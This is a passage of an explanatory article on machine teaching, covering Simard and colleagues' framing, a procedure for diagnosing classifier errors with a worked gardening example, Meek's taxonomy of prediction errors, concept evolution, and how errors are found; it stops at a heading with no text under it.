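# Machine Teaching: Training a Model by Pointing Out Its Errors

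## What machine teaching is and where it came from

Machine teaching is a way to build machine-learning models in which a person who knows the subject inspects a model's behaviour, finds its errors and supplies the knowledge to correct them. This person need not know how learning algorithms work. *Machine teaching*, a 2019 Microsoft article on the company's work in this area, explains the idea by comparing it to how people teach each other. Someone teaching a pupil to recognise tables would probably begin by saying that a table has four legs and a flat top. If the pupil then mistook chairs for tables, the teacher would add that a chair has a back and a table doesn't.

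That last remark is a correction that identifies a particular error and explains why it is one. Supervised learning, the usual way of training an image classifier, doesn't let people make such remarks. An algorithm receives a large set of pictures that people have labelled "table", "chair" or "lamp" and adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. If the model still confuses chairs with tables, people usually add more labelled pictures. Machine teaching gives the person other ways to state what the model is missing. The teacher can use them to correct errors, but also chooses examples, defines the categories and breaks a hard task into easier ones before any error has occurred.

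In *Machine Teaching* (2017), Simard, Amershi and colleagues proposed machine teaching as a research discipline and defined it by contrast with machine learning. Machine learning research tries to improve the learner through better algorithms, while machine teaching research "aims at making the teacher more productive at building machine learning models". The learner is the learning algorithm together with the model it currently produces, and the teacher is the person who transfers knowledge to it. Machine learning papers typically report accuracy on a fixed set of labelled data, whereas machine teaching research measures performance relative to human effort, such as the hours a person spends and how well the work scales to harder problems or more contributors. Simard and colleagues chose definitions that overlap as little as possible but acknowledged exceptions, such as curriculum learning,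 which presents examples to a learner in a planned order and so concerns both teacher and learner.

Patrice Simard, who led the work, put this more briefly in a podcast interview with Microsoft Research (2019), saying that machine learning extracts knowledge from data, whereas machine teaching extracts it from a teacher. His example was teaching someone to buy a car. If he pointed out good and bad cars in a parking lot, the learner might conclude that a good car has a licence plate with an even second digit, and that rule could fit every label. A person teaching another person would say to look at the price, the crash tests and the gas mileage.

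### The problem the 2017 paper set out to solve

Simard and his co-authors began from how a product group typically built a model at the time:

1. The owner of the problem collects data, writes labelling guidelines and perhaps labels a few examples.
2. The owner outsources the labelling of a large portion of the data, for example 50,000 items.
3. The owner examines the labels and may discover that the guidelines were wrong or the sample unsuitable, which means going back to step 1.
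4. A machine-learning expert chooses the algorithm, the architecture and the training settings.
5. Engineers adjust or create the model's input features, train models and test them on a fraction of live traffic.
6. If the system does badly there, everyone returns to step 1.
7. The group deploys the model on all traffic and monitors it, returning to step 1 when performance falls below a critical level.

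One pass through the first six steps typically took weeks. The model might then run for months, until the data shifted, the definition of the task changed or some features disappeared. By then the expert or the key engineer had often moved to another company, and nobody had kept versions of the labels and features. At an internal Microsoft conference in 2016, a panel host asked the audience for their worst nightmare. One woman said it was losing the ability to reproduce a good model, which she had seen happen "hundreds of times" in Bing. Simard used the term "ML litter" for the resulting models, which keep running because other models use their outputs, although no one knows whether they still perform to specification.

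Slow passes also encourage large batches of labels, which are hard to redo if the designer has a change of mind. *ICE*, an earlier paper from the same group (Simard, Chickering and colleagues, 2014), gives the example of a classifier for book reviews that also picks up magazine reviews. If the designer decides that magazine reviews should count after all, much of the labelled data may be invalid. Simard added in the podcast that the process also wastes knowledge. The labelling guidelines already contain what the model needs to know (a page is a cooking recipe because it has a list of ingredients), but the process turns them into 50,000 labels from which an algorithm has to recover that knowledge.

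The evidence here is the authors' experience at one company, Microsoft, and the paper doesn't measure how often models become irreproducible. But Google researchers had described similar problems in a 2014 paper on the "technical debt" of machine-learning systems.

### Teaching as programming

Simard and colleagues' remedy was to treat teaching as a kind of programming. A compiler translates a programmer's code into something a machine can run. In their analogy, the learning algorithm is the compiler, and it converts what the teacher expresses into a function that can run, such as the weights of a neural network or the branches of a decision tree. The source code consists of labels, features and schemas, which state how categories relate to each other. A teacher debugs as a programmer does, by inspecting, editing and testing, but edits or adds knowledge instead of code and retrains instead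 of compiling. A team should therefore keep all of the teacher's actions under version control, as it would with code, so that anyone can rebuild the model later.

The paper concedes that following this analogy sacrifices some performance, because an expert who tunes the algorithm for a particular machine will always outperform a generic system that hides those settings. It compares such tuning to writing assembly code by hand, which programmers mostly gave up because their own time had become the larger cost.

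To show how far apart software engineering and machine learning were, the authors asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write a program that correctly implements the game Tetris, and whether they could do it in a month. Everyone said yes to the first question, and answers to the second ranged from "I think so" to wondering why it would take more than two days. The authors then asked a handful of machine-learning experts whether they could teach a machine to recognise kitchen utensils in an image as well as they could, and whether a month would be enough. One said yes to both questions, but most were unsure about both.

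Tetris has far more possible positions than any engineer could check, so the engineers' confidence can't come from checking them all. The authors attribute it to decomposition. An engineer splits the game into modules, such as scoring, display and input, each small enough to write and test. By this argument, teachers who learned to split concepts in the same way could promise results with similar confidence.

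I would not put much weight on the comparison. I might say the same of any such poll of colleagues, but this one has a more serious problem.

Nobody can write down the rule by which they recognise a whisk, as they could the rules of Tetris. The paper later says that people who label examples do not know which program is running in their heads, and that if they did, they could write it out and skip machine learning. Decomposition helps only as far as the teacher can find parts that are easier to teach than the whole.

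### The vocabulary of teaching

In the 2017 paper, a *concept* is a mapping from any example to a label value. The concept of a recipe page maps web pages containing a cooking recipe to one and all others to zero. A *label* is an example paired with the value the teacher gives it for some concept. The teacher may also answer "undecided", which is useful while the boundaries of the concept are still changing. A *feature* is a concept that gives each example a number, which the model takes as an input. Whether a page contains the word "recipe" could be a feature for the recipe concept.

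Teachers can judge a feature against pages they have never labelled. In a small training set, the word "the" might happen to separate recipes from other pages better than the word "recipe" does. A procedure that uses only the training set would then prefer "the", but a person would not. The authors call features chosen by a person immune to over-training, meaning that they cannot reflect accidents of the training data, because the teacher chooses them independently of it. This seems too strong, since a teacher who adds a feature to fix an error on a training example has already looked at the training set.

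A *schema* is a graph of relationships between concepts. It can record that tennis and soccer exclude each other, or that tennis implies sport. If the teacher decides that golf is not a sport, one change to the schema alters what every golf label implies. In *selection*, the teacher finds an example that shows a useful aspect of a concept, usually by searching the sampling set, a large pool of unlabelled examples. A search for "source of proteins" may return recipes for insects, which a teacher building a recipe classifier might never have thought of.

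*Decomposition* means using simpler concepts to express a more complex one. Suppose a teacher labels pages about botanical gardens as gardening and later decides that they don't belong. With a single gardening label, the teacher has to relabel every such page. If botanical gardens were a sub-concept from the start, the teacher only has to change its relation to gardening, however many labels there are. The extra labels don't help the learning algorithm in this case, but they save the teacher work. Simard and colleagues rank decomposition as the highest form of knowledge a teacher provides and say that people have to learn how to do it. They expect teachers to make mistakes in each of these forms and call the mistakes teaching "bugs".

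There is some evidence that teachers want this range of expression. In *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?*, Ramos, Ng and colleagues (2019) gave subject experts office materials and had people play the learning system, so that no software limited what the experts could say. The experts expressed knowledge beyond labels and judged the learner by more than its predictions. Because a person can understand nearly anything, the study is evidence about what teachers would like to say, not about what an algorithm can use.

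### In what sense the learner is a black box

A black box is a model whose outputs a person can observe but whose internal workings they cannot see or do not use. The learner in Simard's method is a black box in the limited sense that the teacher does not need to know the algorithm or its settings. The system's designers should also be able to replace the algorithm, although more teaching may then be necessary.

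The 2017 paper sets three conditions for this to work. The language of features has to let the teacher separate examples in any meaningful way. Adding features has to enlarge the set of functions the system can produce, which the paper states in terms of VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a set of functions is. The algorithm also has to be statistically consistent, so that more labelled examples bring the model closer to the best function available to it. A teacher can then reduce error by adding features or labels without knowing how the system uses them to produce a model.

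The teacher may not be able to see how each sub-concept works internally, but can inspect its labels, features and place in the hierarchy of concepts. ICE, the group's 2014 system, always showed the features the model was using on screen. A neural network that forms its own internal features doesn't provide a list of them, so someone who corrects it from its outputs alone has less information than Simard's teacher.

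### Optimal teaching, active learning and interactive learning

Researchers also use the name "machine teaching" for the mathematical problem of finding an optimal training set for a given algorithm and target model, as Zhu (2015) describes it in *Machine Teaching*. This use predates Simard's paper and appears in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013). "Optimal teaching" is a clearer name for the problem.

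Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, compare three ways of learning on one small task. The learner has to estimate a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, where numbers at or above the cut-off are positive and numbers below it are negative. If the labelled numbers arrive at random, the learner needs on the order of 1,000, because with *n* examples the typical gap between neighbours is 1/*n*. In active learning, the learner chooses which numbers to ask about. Each answer lets it discard half of the remaining interval, so about ten questions are enough. A teacher who already knows the cut-off needs only two examples, one on either side of it and at most 0.001 apart, and two are enough for any finer precision as well.

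The teacher in this example knows the target exactly and, in the basic form of the problem, also knows the learning algorithm. Simard's teacher may be a lawyer who can tell a contract from a summons but could not write the distinction down as a set of parameters, and the system deliberately hides the algorithm from the teacher. The literature sometimes conflates the two kinds of machine teaching. *Know Thy Student* (2022), for example, cites Simard's 2017 paper alongside Zhu's work as a source for the optimal-training-set problem. The two kinds do overlap in one of the cases Zhu and colleagues include, that of human experts who train text classifiers. Zhu and colleagues note that such experts could teach through features or rules if the algorithm accepts them.

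Machine teaching differs from active learning in who takes the initiative. The ICE paper calls it active learning when the teacher may only label examples that the machine selects, and interactive learning when the teacher can also suggest examples or features. ICE offered both. Interactive machine learning is a broad category of systems that update a model step by step as a user acts on it, whether or not the user means to teach. *Addressing UX Practitioners’ Challenges in Designing ML Applications* (2023) found it useful in practice to distinguish teaching from interactive learning in general, because many of the user-experience designers in the study had goals that fitted interactive machine teaching better.

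### Where the authors thought it unnecessary

Simard and colleagues wrote that machine teaching is not needed when data is useful without a person interpreting it. They listed computer vision, speech understanding, genomics, click prediction and financial forecasting as areas where labelled data is abundant and where powerful algorithms or hardware may be the better strategy. Their own cases were narrower, such as routing customer feedback on a start-up's new product or helping a paralegal sift through hundreds of thousands of briefs. The kitchen-utensils question, which they use for much of their argument for decomposition, is a slightly odd choice because it comes from computer vision.

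They held this view in 2017, but members of the group soon moved past it. In *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models*, Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to vision because, they argued, deep networks give the people who build detectors little control over how the models develop. The boundary has also moved in the other direction, since large language models can now classify many kinds of text from a short description and few or no labelled examples.

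### Rewards and human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the result but doesn't indicate what a better action would have been. The algorithm then adjusts the system to make actions with high rewards more likely. Microsoft's article describes a program that learns to calibrate factory equipment in simulation, with rewards and penalties that depend on how quickly and precisely it does so.

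Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this to tasks for which no one can write a scoring formula. People compare outputs and say which they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then use the reward model's scores to train the first model. RLHF became a standard way to train chatbots. Unlike the remark about the backs of chairs, a preference or a reward ranks what the model produced without identifying what it missed.

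### The history of the group

Simard worked at Bell Labs in the same group as Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio before he joined Microsoft. He began the machine teaching effort around 2012, after noticing that nearly all papers at machine-learning conferences tried to improve algorithms on curated benchmarks. He placed the effort in Microsoft Research because he feared that a product group would demand results at once. The ICE system followed in 2014 and the position paper in 2017. By then the ideas had reached LUIS, a Microsoft service for understanding short texts. The group also built PICL, a tool for teaching text classifiers. In 2018 Microsoft bought Bonsai, whose founder, Mark Hammond, had arrived at a similar idea by watching neuroscientists train animals step by step. Bonsai applied the idea to reinforcement learning, with an expert writing a "lesson plan" for the system.

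In 2019 Simard's team left Microsoft Research for the Experiences and Devices group, to work on Office and related products. In the podcast recorded at the time, he placed machine teaching between deep learning and the expert systems of thirty years earlier. He described expert systems as all features and no labels, and deep learning as roughly the reverse. He believed in the direction but said the possibility of leading people the wrong way kept him up at night.

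In *Interactive machine teaching* (2020), Ramos, Meek, Simard and colleagues restated the approach as a branch of human–computer interaction. They built a teaching environment, used it to observe how people without machine-learning training teach, and set out six research challenges for the field. Gonzalo Ramos later continued this work in another group at Microsoft Research. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, Taneja, Sikka and Goel adopted the term in much the same sense in *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching* (2022) and proposed a general framework for designing machine-teaching systems.

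## How one error is diagnosed and repaired

When a model puts a web page in the wrong category, the teacher has to find the cause before she can repair the error. One of her earlier labels may be wrong, the model may lack a feature that separates this page from others, or the model may only need another example. Simard and colleagues propose a procedure, Algorithm 1 in their paper, to help her tell these causes apart. It relies on whether the training set is *realizable*, meaning that the system can produce a function that gives every training example the teacher's label.

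### Algorithm 1

1. While the training set is realizable, the teacher checks whether the model meets her quality criteria and stops if it does.
2. If it doesn't, she explores the sampling set until she finds an example for which the model predicts the wrong label.
3. She adds that example to the training set with the right label. The system retrains, and she returns to step 1.
4. If the training set is no longer realizable, she checks whether a wrong label is the cause and corrects it if so.
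5. If the labels are right, the cause is feature blindness: no available feature distinguishes examples that need different labels. She can add or edit a basic feature, teach a new concept and use it as a feature, or change the constraints between labels.
6. She repeats steps 4 and 5 until the training set is realizable and then returns to step 1.

An error on a new page doesn't by itself show what is wrong, because the model may never have had a similar example. Adding the page to the training set can fix the error and also helps diagnose it. If retraining removes the error, the model only lacked an example. If the model can't fit the enlarged training set, more examples of the same kind won't help, and the teacher has to look for a wrong label or a missing feature.

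The teacher limits the model's complexity by adding features only when the existing ones fail. Simard and his co-authors argue that this removes the need for traditional regularization, a penalty on complexity that makes a model less likely to fit accidents in the training data.

The paper leaves out two difficult parts of the procedure. It doesn't explain how to find errors efficiently, beyond suggesting that teachers search with queries built from their own concepts, and it doesn't define the quality criteria for stopping. The paper suggests that a teacher could simply pause after a set amount of time. Deciding when to stop is hard because her labelled examples come from her own searches, so the model's accuracy on them may differ greatly from its accuracy on the pages it will process in use.

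The authors expect one person who knows the subject to run this loop without an engineer. The tool, not the teacher, therefore has to ensure that a feature is available for any meaningful distinction she can make, a property they call *feature completeness*. The sampling set should also contain every important type of document. They advise collecting unlabelled data indiscriminately, because storing it costs almost nothing compared with teaching, and a filtered collection may lack the examples that would expose an error.

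Concepts should also be modular. The tool keeps each concept in a project and trains related projects together, because retraining one can affect the others. Projects outside that group use fixed versions of its concepts until their teachers decide to update. A teacher can repair a classifier for botanical gardens without unexpectedly changing a colleague's travel classifier.

### A gardening classifier over four turns

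Suppose a teacher wants to find web pages about gardening. She uses a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" when the total is above zero. It starts with one feature, which is 1 if the page contains the word "garden" and 0 otherwise. She has labelled one page, a football report, as "no", and the model outputs "no" for everything.

She searches for "garden" and finds the home page of a botanical garden. She considers this gardening, so the model's "no" is an error, and she adds the page with the label "yes". The feature separates this page from the football report, so retraining is enough to repair the error.

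Next she searches for "bonsai" and finds a guide to repotting a juniper. The guide never uses the word "garden", so the model outputs "no" again. After she adds the guide as a "yes", the training set is no longer realizable, because the guide and the football report have the same feature value but different labels. She checks both labels and finds them right, so the problem is feature blindness. She adds a feature for the word "bonsai".

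On the third turn she finds the page of another botanical garden, with ticket prices and a café menu. The model outputs "yes". Reading the page, she realises that her users want to grow plants, not visit them, and she labels it "no". Two botanical-garden pages now have identical feature values and opposite labels. This time an old label caused the conflict, so she changes the label of the home page from the first turn to "no". The system can then fit all four labels by ignoring the word "garden" and outputting "yes" only for "bonsai".

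That model is obviously poor. She soon finds a guide to pruning roses in the garden, which it rejects, although the version before the label change would have accepted it. Once she adds the guide as a "yes", it conflicts with the two botanical-garden pages, since all three contain "garden" and not "bonsai". The labels are right, so the model is missing a feature again. She could try the word "tickets", but instead she teaches a separate classifier for botanical gardens, with its own examples, and uses its output as a third feature. The score −0.5 + garden + bonsai − botanical garden now has the right sign for every page:

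| Page | Garden | Bonsai | Botanical garden | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football report | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| Botanical garden's home page | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | no |
| Botanical garden's ticket page | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | no |
| Repotting a juniper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| Pruning roses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |

This last repair is decomposition. Its drawback is that the botanical-garden classifier needs its own teaching loop, and any errors it makes become errors of the gardening classifier. Decomposition also doesn't settle every case. If a botanical garden publishes advice on pruning roses, the page scores −0.5 and the model rejects it. The teacher can treat that as the next error, or she can mark such pages as "don't care", which Simard and colleagues recommend when a pattern is so ambiguous that it would waste her time.

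### The three system requirements and the XOR example

These repairs work only if the system meets the three conditions in the 2017 paper. Each condition lets the teacher remove a different source of error.

*Meaningful features* let her remove feature blindness. The word "meaningful" rules out features such as a hash, a number that a program computes from the text of a document. A hash would distinguish almost any two pages, so it would have separated the juniper guide from the football report, but it would not have helped with the next page about bonsai.

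Approximation error is the gap between the target and the best function the system can produce. *Capacity that grows with the number of features* lets the teacher remove this error by adding features. Estimation error is the gap between that best function and the one the system finds from a limited number of examples. *Consistent learning* lets her remove it by adding labels.

A model may need another feature even when it can already distinguish all the examples. Simard and his co-authors illustrate this with XOR, or "exclusive or". A XOR B is true when exactly one of A and B is true. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, computes a score *w*₀ + *w*₁A + *w*₂B and outputs "yes" when the score is positive. To represent XOR, it would need weights that satisfy four conditions:

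- A = 0, B = 0: *w*₀ < 0
- A = 1, B = 0: *w*₀ + *w*₁ > 0
- A = 0, B = 1: *w*₀ + *w*₂ > 0
- A = 1, B = 1: *w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂ < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives 2*w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 0. Adding the first and the last gives 2*w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂ < 0. No weights can satisfy both, so more labelled examples will never help.

The teacher can get around this by adding the feature A AND B, which is 1 only when both A and B are 1. The score −0.5 + A + B − 2(A AND B) then has the right sign in all four cases:

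| A | B | A AND B | Score | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | no |

Logistic regression can learn A AND B from the original two features, for example with the score −1.5 + A + B. The teacher can therefore teach A AND B as a separate concept and pass that model's output to the XOR model. Used in sequence, the two linear models can represent XOR, which neither could represent alone.

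Algorithm 1 classifies this repair as one for feature blindness, which is slightly misleading. A and B already distinguish the four cases, but logistic regression is limited in the functions it can form from them. A teacher would therefore be mistaken to look for an overlooked property of the examples.

### Four types of prediction error

A more careful classification came from one of Simard's co-authors. Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, divides errors into four types:

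| Type | Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling error | A label in the training set differs from the target | The teacher inspects the labels | Correct the label |
| Representation error | No function the learner can produce fits the correctly labelled examples | The error remains although the labels are right and the learner is not at fault | Add a feature, or use a learner with a richer set of functions |
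| Learner error | A function that fits exists, but the algorithm chose another | Retraining with a weaker penalty removes the error | Use an algorithm that always fits the training set when it can |
| Boundary error | The training set lacks an example | Adding the example and retraining removes the error | Keep the example |

Feature blindness is one kind of representation error, and the XOR problem is another.

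Meek proves that these types cover every case. Suppose the model is wrong about an example in the training set. If the set contains a wrong label, there is a mislabelling error. If all the labels are right, there is a learner error if the learner could have produced a function that fits them, and a representation error if it couldn't. For an example outside the training set, Meek adds the example with its correct label and retrains. If the new model fits every training example, the original mistake was a boundary error. If not, one of the other types applies.

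The proof shows that a training set with an error has at least one of these problems, but the problem may be unrelated to that error. For example, the training set could contain a wrong label on a page about tennis when the error is about roses. The teacher still has to work out which problem to repair.

A teacher can rule out learner errors by choosing a suitable algorithm. Meek calls an algorithm consistent if it fits the training set whenever one of its functions can. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights has this property because it maximizes the probability of the training labels. A function that misclassifies any training example gives that example's label a probability of at most one half, so the probability of all the labels together is also at most one half. If a function separates the classes, increasing its weights can bring that probability as close to 1 as desired,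 so maximizing the probability leads to a function that separates them. A penalty on large weights removes this guarantee. In Meek's two-dimensional example, logistic regression fits all the training examples at a penalty strength of 0 but misclassifies some at 0.5 and 1.0.

This property differs from the statistical consistency in the 2017 paper, which concerns what happens as the number of examples grows. A fixed penalty can cause errors on a small training set yet matter less as examples accumulate. Algorithm 1 also needs consistency in Meek's sense, because otherwise the teacher might search for a missing feature when the penalty caused the error. Meek allows that an inconsistent learner may sometimes be preferable because it does better on new examples. The teacher could then vary the strength of the penalty to check for learner errors.

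No program can reliably tell a mislabelling error from a representation error. Suppose a model has no features, and the teacher has labelled one page as 1 and another as 0. The second label may be a mistake, because every page should be labelled 1. Or both labels may be correct, and the model lacks a feature that distinguishes the pages, such as one with the value 5 for the first page and 7 for the second. The training data are the same in either case, so a person has to decide.

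Software can make that decision easier by showing the teacher only the examples that conflict. Meek calls the smallest training set that contains an error an *invalidation set*. For a consistent linear learner with *d* features, it has at most *d* + 2 examples. This follows from a geometric theorem that Paul Kirchberger published in 1903: if the points in every group of *d* + 2 drawn from two finite sets can be separated by a flat boundary according to their set, then a flat boundary can separate the two sets entirely. XOR, which has two features, reaches this limit because a linear classifier can fit any three of its four cases but not all four.

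A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new example the label of the closest training example, so it fails to fit a training set only when two examples have identical feature values but different labels. Those two examples are always enough to show the problem. The juniper guide and the football report are such a pair, and a teacher would see the problem at once. With a linear classifier and a hundred features, she might have to compare up to 102 pages, although the worst case is probably rare.

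### What features and labels cost

Algorithm 1 makes the teacher wait for an error before adding a feature, even if she already knows that the feature will be useful. *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels* (Meek, Simard and Zhu, 2016) examines the drawbacks of this rule by comparing it with "open featuring", in which the teacher may add a feature or a label at any time.

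They count how many features and labels an ideal teacher needs. This teacher knows the target, the learner and every object the model will have to classify, and never mislabels anything. If a linear classifier has enough features to represent the target, the teacher needs at most one more label than there are features. That means at most eleven labels for ten features and two for a single feature, as in the example of a teacher who places one number on either side of a cut-off.

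If the teacher may add features only after errors, the limit on labels doubles. Suppose that ten features are enough and no smaller selection from them would be. The first nine must then be too few, and by Kirchberger's theorem at most eleven labelled examples are needed to prove it. No linear classifier can fit those examples using fewer of the nine either, because removing features never lets it fit examples it couldn't fit before. The teacher can therefore use the same examples to justify adding all ten features one at a time. She needs at most eleven more labels to teach the concept itself, for a total of at most 22.

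An ideal teacher gains nothing by waiting for errors before adding features. Waiting can even force her to use more labels, because once the features are sufficient, she can't add another that would make the concept simpler to teach. Meek and colleagues defend the rule for teachers who sometimes choose bad features or who get ideas for good ones by looking at conflicting examples.

How much harm a bad feature can do depends on the learner. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, an irrelevant feature can push similar objects far apart, so that many of them need a labelled example nearby. In an example with nine objects, an ideal teacher with one feature needs three labels. Adding a poor second feature raises this to seven, while adding a better one instead lowers it to two. In general, the number of features does not limit how many labels this classifier needs, and a single bad feature can increase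 the number of labels roughly in proportion to the number of objects. With a linear classifier, there is such a limit, and each new feature raises it by only one label.

These results give a good reason to prefer simple learners for this kind of teaching, but they don't predict how long a real person would take. The analysis counts every feature and every label as equal work, although thinking of the botanical-garden concept is much harder than labelling a page. It also assumes the teacher knows the target completely, as in optimal teaching. The authors recommend testing the rule with people.

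### When the teacher changes her mind

Meek defines a wrong label as one that differs from the target, and his proofs assume that the target stays the same. In the gardening example, the teacher's first label was right by her own understanding at the time, but she later changed the concept. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, introduced the term *concept evolution* for changes in a person's idea of a category. The University of Cambridge's lecture slides *Labelling* (2024) distinguish this from concept drift, in which labels change over time. In concept evolution, the pages may be the same as before.

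Kulesza and his co-authors ran five experiments on the subject, including a controlled laboratory study. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) describes one in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert's two sets of labels agreed on 81.7% of the pages (standard deviation 6.8 percentage points) and differed on about 37 pages.

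The researchers tested whether these changes were symmetric, meaning that changes from one label to another were about as common as changes in the opposite direction. Some changes may have been careless slips, but random slips should roughly cancel out. For six of the nine experts, changes in one direction were significantly more common, which suggests that their idea of the category had shifted. Nine people are a small sample, but they were experts in machine learning, who presumably knew that inconsistent labels are harmful.

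Kulesza and colleagues propose *structured labelling* as a remedy. It lets people sort pages into groups within the "yes" and "no" categories and name each group. Someone who labels pages about cats might set up a group for lions and another for cat posters. If she later decides that lions don't count as cats, she can move the whole group. She can also split or merge groups, and the names help her remember what she decided earlier.

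An assisted version recommends a group for each new page. A patent with almost the same title, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, describes how this can work. The software compares a new item with the items already in each group, for instance by how many distinctive words they share, and suggests the most similar group. It can also propose a description for a group from search terms associated with its pages.

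In the evaluation that Amershi summarises, people using structured labelling revised their labels more often, labelled more consistently and preferred it to the traditional method. The tests she reports for revisions, consistency and the number of groups were all statistically significant, with the weakest at p < 0.038. More revisions are a good sign because they mean that people went back and applied their new understanding to old pages. The experiments measured whether people agreed with themselves, so they can't show that the final concept was useful. Consistency still matters, because a learner can't find a single function that fits contradictory labels.

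It is hard to know how common this problem is in existing datasets. *Consistency is Key* (2023), a systematic review of natural language processing research, found that studies often report whether different annotators agree but rarely whether the same annotator agrees with herself over time. Detailed guidelines are only a partial solution. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) points out that complete guidelines are often too much work to write, even for concepts that seem simple, and that screening out workers who disagree can reject honest work.

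Disagreement can also help the person who defines the categories. Park (2024) built DynamicLabels, a system in which crowd workers label examples and suggest changes to the set of labels. In a study with 16 participants, the suggestions helped machine-learning practitioners notice weaknesses in their categories.

Decomposition serves the same purpose as grouping in structured labelling, which organises the labels a teacher has already given. But decomposition also produces classifiers, such as one for botanical gardens, that recognise pages she has never seen.

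### When the target is out of reach

All of these repairs depend on the target being realizable. Simard and colleagues assume that a teacher can build any concept she wants from the available features and from models used as features. They also need this assumption because they expect the model to be correct on any page, just as a programmer expects a sorting function to work on any list. They call this principle *distribution robustness*. It matters because their teacher finds examples through searches, so her training set may look nothing like the pages the model is later used on.

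XOR shows why that expectation fails without realizability. A linear classifier that has only the features A and B can get three of the four cases right, so the best one gets the rarest case wrong. Suppose A and B are both true in 5% of the teacher's examples, and each of the other cases is more common. The best classifier then outputs "yes" whenever A or B is true, and is wrong on only 5% of the training set. If both are true on half of the pages it classifies in use, it will be wrong half the time. Adding the feature A AND B lets the classifier get every case right, so the proportions no longer matter.

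The assumption can fail because the necessary information is missing. If two botanical gardens have pages with identical text and only the photographs show that one offers gardening courses, no feature of the text will separate them. Algorithm 1 lets the teacher leave the loop only while the training set is realizable, so if she can't repair a conflict, the procedure as written never ends. She can resolve the conflict by labelling pages "don't care", but the model's behaviour on them is then undefined.

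Feature completeness doesn't guarantee efficient teaching either. Simard and his co-authors note that a simple feature language may require a large number of sub-models, while a language powerful enough to avoid this may turn teachers into engineers.

The test for realizability also becomes weaker as the teacher adds features. A linear classifier with *d* features can fit any labelling of *d* + 1 examples, unless the examples line up in a special way. With 100 features, it can usually fit 101 examples even if some of the labels are wrong. The wrong labels then cause no training errors, so the procedure doesn't prompt the teacher to check them. Algorithm 1 is therefore most informative while the model is small, which supports its rule of adding features only when necessary.

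### Deep networks that make their own features

A deep neural network is an extreme case of this problem. It forms features in its internal layers during training and can, for example, compute A AND B to represent XOR, so the teacher no longer has to supply that kind of feature. But large networks can often fit every label in their training set, including wrong ones. The training set is then almost always realizable, so the teacher mostly finds errors, adds examples and retrains, and rarely reaches the part of Algorithm 1 that repairs labels and features.

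This often works, but the teacher no longer learns what caused the error. If retraining removes the error on the rose-pruning page, the network may have learned to distinguish growing plants from visiting them, or it may have memorised the page. The training error is zero either way, so she can find out only by trying other pages. The nearest-neighbour classifier can also fit almost anything, and there is no general limit on the number of labels it may need. That result is a reason for caution with deep networks, although it doesn't apply to them directly because they generalise differently.

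Feature blindness can also occur when developers keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a linear classifier on its outputs, as they often do. These outputs are the features, and if the network gives two pages nearly the same values, the classifier can hardly separate them. Meek's analysis still applies here, but it is less helpful. With 768 outputs, a common size, a minimal conflict could involve up to 770 examples, and the outputs have no names to guide the teacher.

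Simard and colleagues criticised deep learning on similar grounds in 2017, calling it a form of "machine learning behaviorism" that tries to learn complex concepts from input-output pairs alone. They argued that features learned from unlabelled data work best where data is plentiful, and may miss a rare misspelling that matters in one field, especially if the same string is more common elsewhere with another meaning. They offered no experiment to support this, and networks have since become much better at handling rare cases. They didn't want to replace deep learning, and wrote that it combines easily with their own approach.

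A developer can combine them by adding the teacher's features to the network's, for example by attaching the output of the botanical-garden classifier to the 768 outputs and retraining the linear part. Language models have made such features much easier to create, because a teacher can ask one whether a page invites people to visit a garden and use the answer as a feature. She can then express distinctions that would have been very hard to build from lists of words. But she can't make the classifier rely on her feature if the network's own outputs already fit the training labels. She would have to intervene on the concepts inside the network to control which features the classifier uses.

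## How the teacher finds the errors

A teacher can correct an error only after someone has noticed it, and Simard and colleagues left open how she should find errors. The model's output does not show which answers are wrong. A classifier gives the same "no" when it wrongly rejects a guide to bonsai as when it correctly rejects a football report, and the teacher may have millions of pages to look through.

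### What random checking misses

The simplest method is to check pages at random. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the pages the model processes is about bonsai, and the model wrongly rejects all of them. The chance that 1,000 random pages include none about bonsai is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The teacher would have to check about 3,000 pages to bring that chance down to 5%. Meanwhile, a service that classifies a million pages a day would make about 1,000 of these errors daily.

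The problem gets worse when a model has many rare faults. If it fails on 50 kinds of page, each making up 1 in 1,000 pages, it is wrong on about 5% of all pages. A random check of 1,000 pages would turn up roughly 50 errors, and the teacher might think she had a good picture of what was wrong. On average, though, the check would miss about 18 of the 50 kinds entirely.

She also needs enough examples. In their paper on ICE, Simard and colleagues suppose that one web page in 10,000 is a book review and that a model needs about 1,000 reviews to recognise them accurately. Someone labelling random pages would have to go through about ten million to find that many, which would take eight years of full-time work at ten pages a minute.

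Checking random pages lets the teacher estimate how often the model is wrong. If it gets 30 of 1,000 random pages wrong, its true error rate is probably between 2% and 4%. Ruling out further errors in an arbitrary model would require checking every possible input, so any faster method has to assume that errors have something in common, such as an ambiguous score or a shared subject.

### Why confident errors escape uncertainty sampling

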